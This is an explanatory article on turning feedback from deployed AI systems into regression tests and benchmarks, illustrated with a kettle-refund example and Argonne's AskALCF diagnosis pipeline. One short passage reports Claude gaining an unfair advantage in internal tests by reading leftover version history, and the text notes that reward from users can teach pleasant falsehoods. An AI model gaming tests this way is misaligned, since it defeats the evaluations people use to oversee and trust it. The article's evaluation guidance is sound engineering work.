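# Feedback from deployed AI systems: making tests from it, and limits on learning from live use

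## Feedback from a live AI system, and what can be done with it

When people outside the development team use an AI system for real work, they also judge it. They correct its answers, replace them, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sometimes later events show whether the system was right. A feedback record is a stored interaction with a live system, together with what a person or later events showed about it. A busy service can gather thousands of interactions in a month. These records are valuable because tests written in advance contain only the problems their writers thought of. However, the records are incomplete, and many of the judgements in them are wrong.

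Feedback from a live AI system raises two practical questions. The first is how to turn a complaint about one answer into a test that every later version of the system has to pass. The second is whether a system should learn from its users' feedback by itself while it runs, or only through new versions that people have reviewed and tested and can withdraw.

### From a question to a stored record

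Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chat assistant whether she can return headphones she bought forty days ago. The shop accepts returns within thirty days, or within sixty if the goods are faulty. The assistant consists of a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a good deal of ordinary software around it.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service assistant of this kind in live use. The LLM first works out what the customer wants and rewrites the question as a search query. The software then searches a library of frequently asked questions and, in parallel, checks details of the customer's case against the company's rules. A second, smaller model ranks the retrieved articles by relevance. The LLM picks from these candidates and can answer, ask for more information or hand the conversation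 to a human. Ordinary code, outside the LLM's control, limits how often the LLM may ask and determines when a handoff is appropriate.

For each request, the system logs how it classified the question, which rules matched, how the candidate articles scored and why it made its final choice. Engineers call this log a trace. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for people who build such products, defines a trace as the complete record of actions, messages, tool calls and retrieved data from the first query to the final response. If the assistant tells our customer that returns close after thirty days when her headphones are broken, the search may have missed the article on faulty goods, or found it but ranked it fortieth. The LLM may also have had the right article and chosen another, or it should have asked whether the headphones worked. Each of these faults needs a different repair, and engineers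 could not tell from the chat alone which one occurred.

### Four kinds of feedback

The trace contains what the system did. Whether that was any good has to come from somewhere else.

A correction is feedback that states what the system should have answered or done. The customer might write back that her headphones are broken and that the shop's own website gives her sixty days. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, staff also make corrections. When a conversation passes to a staff member, that person sees the question, the attempted answer and the candidate articles, and marks the article that would have solved the problem. Corrections are plentiful and arrive quickly, usually within the same conversation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 chatbot conversations message by message and found that more than half of users' later messages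 contained feedback, most of it negative. Much of this feedback isn't a correction, though, because some users only rephrase the request and others say the answer is wrong without saying what it should have been.

A user's correction may apply only to that user. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The correction is useful for helping that user, but it isn't a reason to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. They used a model to classify negative feedback from real chats, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the classifications in a sample.

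An override is a person's decision to replace or stop the system's action. It measures whether someone with the authority to intervene was willing to let the action stand. The feedback arrives as soon as that person acts, which takes seconds in a car and may take hours in a support queue. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar feedback from Airbnb, where 40 support staff recorded whether they adopted the model's draft reply, and why, in more than 5,000 cases.

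The reason is the part most often missing or misread. Suppose the headphones work, the assistant correctly refuses the return, and a member of staff grants a refund out of goodwill. In the log, this looks the same as correcting a mistake. Even when staff write their decisions down, the records need checking. When reviewers at Airbnb compared the recorded adoption decisions with what staff actually sent to customers, the agreement score was 0.775 out of 1. An override also prevents anyone from seeing what the original action would have led to, and this missing result is called an unobserved outcome.

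A rating is a user's verdict on an output, such as a thumbs-up, a score out of five, or a vote between two answers. Users usually give it in seconds, at the end of the exchange. It measures how the user felt about the whole experience, so the typical error is a thumbs-down on a true but unwelcome answer, which the customer with working headphones and a forty-day-old receipt might well give. Conversely, Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots for going along with improper requests.

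A customer's politeness in the chat doesn't predict the score either. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer who wrote politely about a refund that would not go through, thanked the support agent, and then gave a 1 out of 5 because the process was "too convoluted". The score alone doesn't show whether the customer was rating the agent, the refund system or the company's policy.

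Few users rate their conversations, and those who do are not representative. Of the 70,450 support conversations in Potteiger's data, 5.55% carried a rating, and about 70% of those ratings were 5s. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) studied a consumer-goods firm whose customers rated only 537 of 8,880 conversations. The rated conversations averaged 3.62 out of 5, while an LLM's estimates of satisfaction from all 8,880 transcripts averaged 2.91. The size of that gap deserves some caution, because Hong and Potteiger work for the company whose software produced the estimates, and the estimates correlated with customers' own ratings at about 0.65. But the direction is plausible, because a customer who has given up on a company has little reason to fill in its survey.

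An outcome record shows what happened after the system acted, such as whether the customer wrote again about the same headphones, or whether the refund went through or she disputed the charge with her bank a month later. This feedback is the closest to what the shop cares about, but it is also the slowest, arriving anywhere from minutes to months later. Somebody also has to connect the later event to the earlier conversation, which many companies never do. Wu and colleagues report that reviewers judged 89.52% of sampled conversations correct after launch, against 79.00% for the older system, but their evaluation does not cover business outcomes.

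Silence is an ambiguous outcome, though it is easy to count as success. A customer who never comes back may be satisfied, or may have bought her next headphones elsewhere. Outcomes also have causes other than the system's answer. A delayed parcel can lead to an angry second message even when the first answer was faultless.

None of the four kinds of feedback covers everything users encounter. hamel.dev warns that a team that reviews only conversations with negative feedback will miss the problems nobody reports, and recommends including some randomly chosen conversations in every batch.

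### Three uses of a record

The mildest use of the record is to turn it into a test case, which leaves the system unchanged. A test case is a fixed input with its context and a rule for deciding whether the output is acceptable. If a team runs it after every change to check that something that used to work still works, it is a regression test. A benchmark is a set of test cases used to compare systems or versions by score. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of test cases, including previously observed failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, its instructions or its document library changes.

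Entering the original question again is often not enough to test for a past failure. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents (LLMs that act through software tools), discusses failures such as a wrongly issued refund. The same model can produce different text from identical input, and the order database has changed since the incident, so a rerun may pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. *Chronicle*'s solution is to replay parts of the stored record in place of the live tools, which is another reason to keep the whole trace.

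A test also needs a grader, the code, person or model that decides whether the output passes. Teams often use an LLM as the judge, but it can fail in the cases where feedback was most informative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had each of two models repair them, once with a simulated user's feedback and once without. They then selected the cases in which only the version with feedback fixed the error. In those cases, the judge chose the fixed answer only 54.6% of the time for the larger repair model and 80.9% for the smaller one. The figures were lower on feedback from real chats, 34% and 54%, but the automatic check used there to decide whether an answer was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators, so the results on planted errors are better evidence.

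The second use is to edit the material around the model: its standing instructions (the prompt), its knowledge base, or the memory it keeps between conversations. If the headphones answer went wrong because the library had no article on faulty goods, somebody writes one. Such edits can change behaviour a great deal. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other must first obtain the patient's history, current medicines and allergies. The paper writes behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software and text around it, and C is the setting in which people use it, so an edit of this kind changes S but not M.

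Edits of this kind are easy to read and check. Wu and colleagues tested three rounds of small prompt changes on 200 stored conversations, checking each time which failures had been fixed and whether any conversations that had passed now failed. The share of conversations handled correctly rose from 79.0% to 83.5%.

The third use changes the model itself. An LLM contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces, and training adjusts them. The simplest method shows the model an example of a good answer and shifts the weights to make that answer more probable. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, needs no example. The training program repeatedly has the model produce an answer, obtains a score for it (the reward), and shifts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The score can come from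 a rule, a user's rating, or a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The procedure works the same way whatever the score was meant to measure, so if customers reward pleasant falsehoods, the model becomes more likely to produce them.

In Airbnb's experiment, the choice of training records affected which scores improved. Training on the replies that staff clearly preferred raised the model's helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered its score for citing the right documents from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the preferred replies that staff had also adopted, both scores rose above the starting point, to 0.718 for helpfulness and 0.137 for citation. So choosing the better of two drafts and deciding to use one with a customer provide different information, even when the same person does both.

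Changes to weights are hard to inspect and can affect behavior they weren't meant to change. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, a post from the software company LangChain, Chase (2026) says the main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new material tends to get worse at things it could do before. Regression tests exist partly to catch this, but a record used in training is no longer a fair test of the model trained on it. Wu and colleagues kept 200 conversations sealed for the final check.

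### Between live learning and controlled updates

In live learning, a system changes automatically based on its interactions with users, and no person approves each change. In a controlled update, a team builds a new version offline, tests and approves it, releases it in stages, and can reverse it. A system can fall anywhere between these two, depending on who approves changes, how often they happen, and how easily somebody can undo them.

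The assistant that Wu and colleagues describe sits well towards the controlled end. Its logs go into a review queue and never change the live rules, prompts or articles directly. Each resulting change must pass a replay of stored conversations before it goes live. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system nearer the middle, which checks shipping documents against a set of rules. Once five or more similar errors accumulate, the system automatically starts a revision round, which usually changes one or two rules and tests them on past cases. Agents that write to their own memory during a task are at the least controlled end. Chase contrasts this with updating memory afterwards in an offline job.

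The answer to one of the three questions does not determine the answers to the others. An agent's memory may change in every conversation without anyone's approval, but if it is a text file, a person can open it and delete the bad line. A model's weights usually change less often and with someone's approval, but a team has no simple way to remove what the model learned from one bad record while keeping the rest. If the team kept a copy of the old weights, it can restore them in full. Neither kind of reversal undoes what customers have already done based on the system's answers.

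How often a system is updated also affects how updates are approved. People can review four updates a year, but updates every few hours leave time for little except automatic checks. Frequent updates also tighten the feedback loop in which the system's outputs shape the records it learns from next. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a duty under the EU's AI Act to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operations in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release.

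Updating models slowly also causes problems. Before the Airbnb experiment, updating the models from feedback took three months, during which staff could keep running into the same faults. The new process cut that to weeks. Zhao and colleagues also cite a benchmark of news questions on which models that stopped learning lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy within a few years, even when they could look things up. Much of the urgency, though, concerns facts that somebody can write down. A shop that extends its return period on Monday needs to edit one article by then, but doesn't need to train the model. The argument for quickly updating the weights is stronger for things that staff can recognise but struggle to put into an instruction, such as which of two accurate replies will help an annoyed customer.

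## Turning a user's correction into a test case, step by step

Whether a team repairs a help article, a prompt or the model's weights, it needs to check that the repair worked and that later changes don't undo it. A correction from staff is a good place to start because it contains a real question and somebody's idea of the right answer. But it isn't a test yet, because it is still tied to one customer's circumstances on one day, and the person who made it may have been wrong.

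In this invented example, a customer writes to a kitchen goods shop on 21 October, says that a kettle arrived on 1 October, and asks whether it can still be returned. The shop's AI assistant replies that the refund period is 14 days, so it ended on 15 October. A staff member then tells the customer that the period is 30 days and accepts the return.

### Capturing and reproducing the fault

An engineer starts from the trace and copies the customer's message and the information the assistant had when it answered, which includes the order record, the help articles that the search returned, and the date. The date is easy to forget. If the test doesn't fix it at 21 October, a repaired assistant that runs the test in December will correctly refuse the return and fail the test. The engineer also copies the versions of the model, the prompt, the search settings and the article library, because any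 of them could have affected the answer and the old combination is needed to reproduce the fault.

Later runs should test the new system in the original situation. A course page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows one way to do this for a coding agent. Each test record identifies the last version of the code before the original task. The test program restores that version, then adds the agent's current instructions and settings.

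The engineer also removes personal data, and privacy law may limit what the shop can keep. An invented name, address and order number can replace the real ones without affecting the test, but the test depends on the dates. If a redaction tool blanks them out, nobody can tell whether the customer has had the kettle for 20 days or 200. The engineer can keep the dates or shift them all by the same number of days. hamel.dev warns that redaction tools miss sensitive information and that edits can remove the behaviour a team wants to examine, so somebody should read the edited chat before it goes into the test set.

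The engineer then runs the edited case ten times on the version that made the mistake, because an LLM's output varies from run to run. Suppose the assistant gives 14 days in seven runs and 30 days in three. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this behaviour to "flaky" tests in ordinary software, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the system. If all ten runs had been correct, the stored context would probably be missing something important, such as an earlier message or the text of an article before it was edited. The engineer would have to find it, because a case that never fails on the old version can't show that the new version fixed anything.

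### Checking the correction

The staff member may have remembered last year's policy, or may have made an exception and described it as the rule. So the engineer asks the returns manager, who looks up the policy and finds that customers have 30 days to return ordinary stock and 14 days to return clearance stock. The order record shows that the kettle was ordinary stock, so the correction is right. The assistant's search had returned the clearance article, which may explain the mistake.

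A test added without this check can enforce a fault instead of catching it. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied unreviewed tests written by an LLM. They took 145 past changes to three open-source software projects and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. An LLM then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% caught it. Of the tests that enforced a fault, 83% to 91% still did so after several later changes to the projects.

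Those rates come from artificial faults and from tests that nobody reviewed, so they don't predict how often a shop's staff will be wrong. But a mistaken correction can cause the same problem. If the kettle had been clearance stock, a test requiring 30 days would fail every correct answer, and an engineer might change the assistant until it gave the wrong one. Charoosaei and colleagues also provide a way to check a finished test by running it on both the faulty and the fixed version. A useful test fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. If it passes on both, it doesn't detect the fault, and if it fails on both, something is wrong with the test.

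The correction also has to apply to other people, unlike the request for vegan pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a filter that kept factual errors, flaws in logic, safety problems and missing essentials, and discarded matters of taste or personal circumstance. Only 47.9% of real feedback passed. The kettle correction would pass, because anyone with ordinary stock should get the same answer. If the customer had only asked for a shorter reply, the engineer could stop here.

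The engineer may have found ten more chats with the same fault, about toasters and frying pans. Keeping all eleven would make one fault count eleven times in the overall score. One or two cases are enough, with a note of how many complaints they represent. Chats grouped this way should share a cause, not just a topic. hamel.dev gives the example of an LLM that groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although they need different fixes. Similarly, a chat about a refund that never reached the customer's bank doesn't belong with the kettle chat.

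### Writing the pass rule

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026, proposes that two subject experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes a test case. "Gives correct refund information" doesn't meet that standard, because one colleague might pass an answer that mentions the 30 days but not who pays the postage, and another might fail it. A better rule is that the answer must say the kettle can be returned and give either 30 days or 31 October as the limit. hamel.dev recommends a plain pass or fail over a score from 1 to 5, partly because reviewers differ over what separates a 3 from a 4.

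Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with an LLM where answers vary too much for code, and with people mainly to check the other two. In the kettle case, the simplest code would search the answer for "30 days". It would reject the correct answer "you have until 31 October" and accept the wrong answer "our usual 30 days don't apply to you".

Rigid grading can greatly distort results. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found faults in the benchmark, including ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%.

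An LLM judge should therefore check the wording of the kettle answer by answering a narrow question. If the assistant can also register returns itself, code is the better choice for checking them, because a program can look in the shop's database for a return on that order. Anthropic makes the same distinction for an agent that books flights. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but what matters is whether the reservation exists.

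An LLM judge needs testing too. hamel.dev recommends collecting 100 to 200 answers for each type of failure, having an expert mark them as good or bad, and measuring the share of bad answers that the judge catches and the share of good answers that it passes. That would be excessive for a test about one kettle, but the same judge can grade every question about refund periods. Anthropic also advises storing a reference answer, a known good reply that should pass all the graders, because if that reply fails, the fault is in the test.

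The quickest repair is to add a line to the prompt saying that the refund period is 30 days. The assistant would then pass the test, but it would also tell clearance customers that they have 30 days when they have only 14. To prevent this, the engineer copies the case, changes the order to clearance stock and makes 14 days the correct answer. Anthropic's team had a similar problem with web search. Testing only whether a model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything. The team included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. They still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to find a good balance.

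Finally, the case needs an owner and a review date, because the right answer can change. If the shop extends its return period to 45 days, the old test will reject correct answers. The returns team is the natural owner because it will know about the change first. In Anthropic's course, the team responsible for an incident writes the test for it. The review date is for changes that nobody remembers to report.

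The finished record contains the original case and its near-opposite:

| Field | Ordinary kettle | Clearance kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "My kettle came on 1 October. Can I still send it back?" | Same message |
| Context | Ordinary stock; date fixed at 21 October 2026; both returns articles in the library | Clearance stock; otherwise the same |
| Old version | Wrong in 7 of 10 runs | Right in 10 of 10 runs |
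| Origin | Staff correction, which the returns manager confirmed; stands for 11 complaints | Engineer's variation on the first case |
| Pass rule | Accepts the return and gives 30 days or 31 October as the limit | Explains that the 14-day period ended on 15 October |
| Use | Testing only, never training | Testing only, never training |
| Owner | Returns team | Returns team |
| Next review | 1 April 2027, or when the policy changes | Same |

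### When a case moves from a benchmark to the regression tests

The assistant already handles the clearance kettle, so that case can become a regression test immediately. The assistant still fails on the ordinary kettle most of the time, so that case belongs in a benchmark for now, where the team can compare the scores of several proposed fixes.

The two sets should also have different pass rates. A benchmark needs room for improvement, and Anthropic suggests starting with tasks that the system mostly fails. Regression tests should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any drop suggests something has broken. Once the system reliably passes a benchmark case, the case can move to the regression tests, which Anthropic calls "graduating". The ordinary kettle case would move after a repair has passed repeated runs and reached customers. To use the case to measure progress again, the team would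 have to make it harder, for instance by having the customer buy an ordinary kettle and a clearance toaster in the same order.

An example in Anthropic's course shows why old cases are worth keeping. An insurer's coding agent is instructed not to log the contents of requests and responses, because they can contain personal data. Somebody shortens the instruction file and drops that line, which looks safe because two other safeguards cover fields labelled as personal data. When the regression tests run automatically, the agent logs a full response, including an unlabelled free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. Four of the five checks pass, including the one for labelled data, but the fifth fails, and the line goes back in before anyone adopts the change.

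hamel.dev suggests running a test less often or retiring it if it always passes, because it then provides little information. This applies particularly to tests that rely on an expensive LLM judge. The exceptions are cheap checks and tests for serious failures. This is compatible with Anthropic's advice once cost is considered. The shop can run a database check after every change and save the LLM-judged kettle case for releases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* also keeps its frozen set small.

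Sources disagree more substantially about whether to write tests before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic recommends writing them for abilities that a system doesn't have yet. hamel.dev generally advises against this, arguing that nobody can foresee how an LLM will fail, and prefers to test for errors that people have actually found. The disagreement doesn't affect test cases made from corrections, because the failure has already happened. Anthropic also considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a good first set.

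### Why one pass is not enough

Suppose a repaired assistant gives the right answer in 90% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it passes three in a row is 0.9³, or about 73%. A system that succeeds with probability *p* on each run passes *k* runs in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, which Anthropic calls pass^k. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. For the same assistant and three runs, it is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%.

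The right measure depends on the product. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate three solutions and keep the one that works. The shop's kettle customers each get only one answer, so pass^k is the better measure for the shop. If three customers ask the same question, there is a 27% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer.

The same arithmetic shows that a short run of passes proves little. An assistant that is right half the time will pass three runs in a row one time in eight. To be reasonably sure that the success rate is above 90%, the engineer needs about 29 passes without a failure, because an assistant at exactly 90% would do that less than 5% of the time. Few teams will run every case 29 times after every change, but they can reserve the long runs for cases where a failure would do real harm.

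The calculation also assumes that the runs don't affect one another. Anthropic advises starting each run from a clean state, because leftover files or a shortage of memory can make many runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

Looking at related cases together also gives more information from the same number of runs. *CASPER* (2026) addresses the problem that a single failure of an LLM-based system may be chance, while a score for the whole test set is too coarse to show which behaviour has changed. It groups similar cases that tend to pass and fail at similar rates, and uses the system's logs to decide which groups a change is most likely to have affected. In the shop, questions about return periods might form one group. If five of the group's twelve cases fail after a change to the search software, that is much better evidence of a fault than one failed run about a kettle.

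### Keeping training and test records apart

If the shop also trains its model on the correction, the kettle case is no longer a fair test of how the model handles new questions. The model could pass because it now takes the type of stock into account, or only because it has learned the answer about this kettle. A fair test needs a different customer and a different product, from a record the shop didn't use in training.

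The kettle case can still work as a regression test after training, because a failure would show that something had broken, but a pass is weaker evidence than it was. The record in the table therefore has a field for its permitted use, which the engineer should fill in before anyone starts collecting training data.

Duplicates make it harder to keep training and test data separate. If the engineer divides the eleven complaints at random, nearly the same question will appear in both sets. It is safer to group the records by cause first, and then assign each whole group to either training or testing.

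People can also leak test records into a system without training it. Each time engineers adjust a prompt after seeing its results on a set of cases, they fit it a little more closely to those cases. hamel.dev describes this problem for LLM judges and recommends dividing the marked examples three ways. Between 10% and 20% can appear in the judge's prompt, 40% to 45% are for repeated checks during development, and the rest stay untouched until one final test. If the final score is much worse than the development score, the judge may be fitted too closely to the development examples. The team then needs a new untouched set for the next final test.

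A system may find the answers while the test is running. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left from earlier attempts. The script in Anthropic's course therefore deletes the folder of tests from the agent's working copy before each run. The shop could make a similar mistake by adding corrected chats to the library its assistant searches. The assistant would then find the kettle conversation, with the correct answer, and pass without choosing between the two returns articles.

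### How much a correction can teach

This effort is worthwhile only if corrections contain something the model couldn't have worked out by itself. Research on chatbot users has produced conflicting findings on whether corrections do.

Liu and colleagues collected answers that users had criticised and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each, one from the original question alone and one after also seeing the first answer and the user's criticism. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them, compared the two. On one of the two chat collections, the version that used the feedback won only 48% of the time when the reward model could see the criticism, and 19% when it couldn't.

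Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the rewritten answers, with mixed results. One of them, Vicuna-7B, initially scored 6.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. In one comparison, it scored 6.38 after training on answers written from scratch and 6.86 after training on answers that used feedback. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it scored 26.0 before training, 27.97 after training on the answers written from scratch, and 23.38 after training on the answers that used feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's instructions are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those instructions less closely. They concluded that such feedback is a noisy source of training data.

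Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful but that the usual way of grading obscures this. They had two models revise 1,000 criticised answers from real chats, with and without the user's feedback, and another model checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

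These figures need some caution because, on the real chats, the automatic check agreed only weakly with human reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison also favours feedback by design, since a model given the user's complaint is more likely to pass a check of whether it addressed that complaint, and addressing the complaint improves the answer only if the user was right.

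The experiment with planted errors is more convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions and introduced four kinds of error, such as swapping cause and effect or removing an essential detail. Kappa was 0.81, and feedback still helped, raising the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. More specific feedback helped more. Across the two models, explaining how to fix the error added about 9 to 32 percentage points, pointing to the problem without explaining the fix added 6 to 17, and saying only that the answer was wrong added 3 to 10. A thumbs-down is therefore useful, but much less so than a specific correction like the shop's "30 days".

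The LLM judge in the previous section often missed repairs that only the revision with feedback contained, choosing correctly in 34% to 54% of the real cases. It wasn't given the user's complaint, and models also seem to have trouble recognising repairs they couldn't have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it needed feedback.

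This could explain part of what Liu and colleagues found, since they too relied on models to compare general quality. It doesn't explain all of it, because their reward model was given the feedback in one comparison and still showed no preference for the answers that used it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that training on feedback would avoid the decline on WildBench. Their results are encouraging for making tests, though. A grader told what the error was agreed well with people, while a judge given only a general question often missed the repair. The kettle's pass rule gives a grader that kind of specific guidance.

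A correction can also improve the grading of other answers. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent attempt office and research tasks once each. A simulated user then returned a score and a comment on each attempt. A fixed copy of the original model used that feedback to write a list of marking criteria (a rubric) and graded seven further attempts at the same task. In one task, the agent had to check whether a research paper's code matched the paper. The rubric written without feedback rewarded answers for finding a match, so an agent that correctly reported a mismatch could lose marks. The rubric written with the user's comment rewarded an accurate comparison, whether or not the agent found a match. The rank correlation between the rubric's scores and the true scores rose from −0.502 to 0.917, where 1 means the same order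 and −1 the reverse.

That was a single example, and the average benefit was smaller. Tan and colleagues used the rubrics to pick the best of seven attempts at each of 100 tasks, then measured how far each pick fell short of the true best. The average shortfall was 16.0 points out of 100 without feedback and 9.9 with it. Feedback from real users would probably help less, because the simulated user had the true marking criteria and could comment on exactly what was missing.

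A wrong comment can also damage a rubric. In one test, the task defined rank 1 as the highest average, but a deliberately misleading comment told the agent to give rank 1 to the lowest, and one criterion in the new rubric included the reversed order. If the shop used staff corrections to write the marking criteria for all its refund questions, one mistaken correction could affect every case. The returns manager would therefore need to approve the criteria as well as the answer to the kettle question.

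## A support assistant at Argonne that changes only after expert review

The engineer in the kettle example had one fault and could read the whole trace by hand, but a team with thousands of stored answers first has to sort them by what went wrong. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs supercomputers for scientists at a US national laboratory in Illinois, has built a system that sorts answers this way for its support assistant, AskALCF.

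Users ask the assistant questions such as how to log in to the Aurora supercomputer or how to request eight of its nodes (separate computers within the machine) in the same rack. Software searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to an LLM, which writes the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to ALCF, the collection includes user guides from Argonne and three other US computing centres, programming guides and manuals for job-scheduling software. A separate tool looks up which machines are busy. Users can give each answer a star rating and a comment, and ALCF promised in *Now Available*, its announcement of the test version, that this feedback would help improve the assistant.

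*AskHPC* (Bondapalli, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier chatbot, from largely the same team, that only answered questions. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026), published in November, adds a second system that examines the stored answers and diagnoses why the bad ones failed. Most of the improvements the team measured are in this diagnosis. They also tested two repairs to the assistant itself, but only offline.

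### Finding the part that failed

Suppose the answer about eight nodes contains a command that doesn't work. Jiang and colleagues distinguish five causes, because a different team has to repair each one:

| Cause | What could have happened | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing documentation | No document explains how to keep nodes in one rack | Documentation writers |
| Failed retrieval | A document explains it, but the search didn't return it | Search engineers |
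| Instructions | The prompt allowed an answer about the wrong machine | Owners of the prompt |
| Model | The LLM had the right passage and invented a command anyway | Team that runs the model |
| Tool | A lookup or another service broke down | Platform team |

Missing documentation and failed retrieval look the same to the user. To tell them apart, the software checks whether the retrieved passages contained enough to answer the question, and then whether the whole document collection did. If the passages were sufficient, any fault lies in how the LLM used them. If only the collection was sufficient, retrieval failed. If neither was sufficient, someone needs to write the missing documentation.

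The check on the passages comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which defines a text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The check needs no answer key, so a team can run it on live questions. An LLM applied it with 93% accuracy to 115 deliberately difficult examples. But the check doesn't establish that the text is true, so an outdated page about Aurora could pass.

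The first check uses the search that the assistant ran. The second adds rewritten queries and a keyword search to find out whether the collection contains the information at all. For a complicated question, an LLM lists what an answer would need to contain and marks the essential items before it sees what the documents cover. Neither check uses the assistant's answer, so a badly written reply can't make good passages look inadequate.

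Even a wide search can miss a page. In a pilot with 97 answers, the software wrongly identified missing documentation as the problem ten times. It still made this mistake four times after the team repaired its inputs. Each mistake would lead a writer to write a page that already exists.

The software applies 28 rules in a fixed order, and the first one that fits determines the cause. It checks for broken tools first, then for answers about the wrong facility or clarifying questions the assistant should have asked, then applies the two sufficiency checks, and checks the quality of the answer last. Quality comes last because an LLM that receives the wrong passages will usually write a poor answer, so checking it first would attribute many search failures to the model.

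An LLM judge that can search the documents itself then reviews the result. The judge and the rules gave different causes for 354 of 2,169 answers (16.3%). The judge can overturn the rules only when one of seven specific kinds of rule decided the cause, and other disagreements go to a person. Jiang and colleagues first tried letting the judge decide whenever it reported high confidence. On 45 held-out answers, this matched the experts 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the rules alone and 71% when the judge always decided. Restricting the judge to the seven kinds of rule also gave 71%. The team chose this restriction because people can inspect the conditions, and because the rules limit the damage if the judge gets worse.

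### Testing changes against expert labels

The team needed a set of correct diagnoses to test whether a change improves the diagnosis. It sampled 150 chat sessions that were not part of the pilot. Three scientists assigned causes to the assistant's answers and explained their reasons, and a fourth settled disagreements, which produced 150 labelled answers. Answers that a reviewer skipped counted as uncertain, not as agreement with the software.

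The team then froze the labels and checked before every evaluation that they hadn't changed, because adjusting them could raise agreement without improving the diagnosis. It used 98 answers for development and held back 52, keeping all the answers from each chat session in the same set for the same reason that all eleven kettle complaints were kept together. Although four experts took part in the labeling, about two thirds of the answers received only one expert's label, which makes the labels less reliable than the number of experts suggests.

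Each trial tested one change. Before the trial, the team had to name the cases that should improve and the cases that should stay the same, and it accepted the change only if both predictions held. Without this rule, an engineer could test a change, find a few answers that happened to improve, and decide afterwards that the change was meant to fix those.

There were 16 trial runs. Four were reference runs, which included the unchanged system and an edit that shouldn't matter. Of the other 12, the team accepted three and rejected nine. Most of the rejected changes tried to alter a judge's conclusion without giving it any new evidence. The table shows how often the diagnosis matched the experts' after each accepted change:

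| Version | Development (98) | Held out (52) | All (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 35 | 108 |
| Judge may overturn certain rules | 80 | 37 | 117 |
| Better checks on passages and clarifying questions | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| Stricter rules on clarifying questions | 83 | 40 | 123 |

On the held-out answers, agreement rose from 67% to 77%, a gain of only five answers. Even if five answers improved and none got worse, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance about one time in 16. The direction is encouraging, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

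### The null edit

The team also measured how often the LLM's diagnosis changed when it should have stayed the same. They made a null edit, which rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. The edit changed the assigned cause for 9 of 171 answers in one run and 11 in another. Only two answers changed in both runs, so the team couldn't remove a fixed group of unstable cases and trust the rest.

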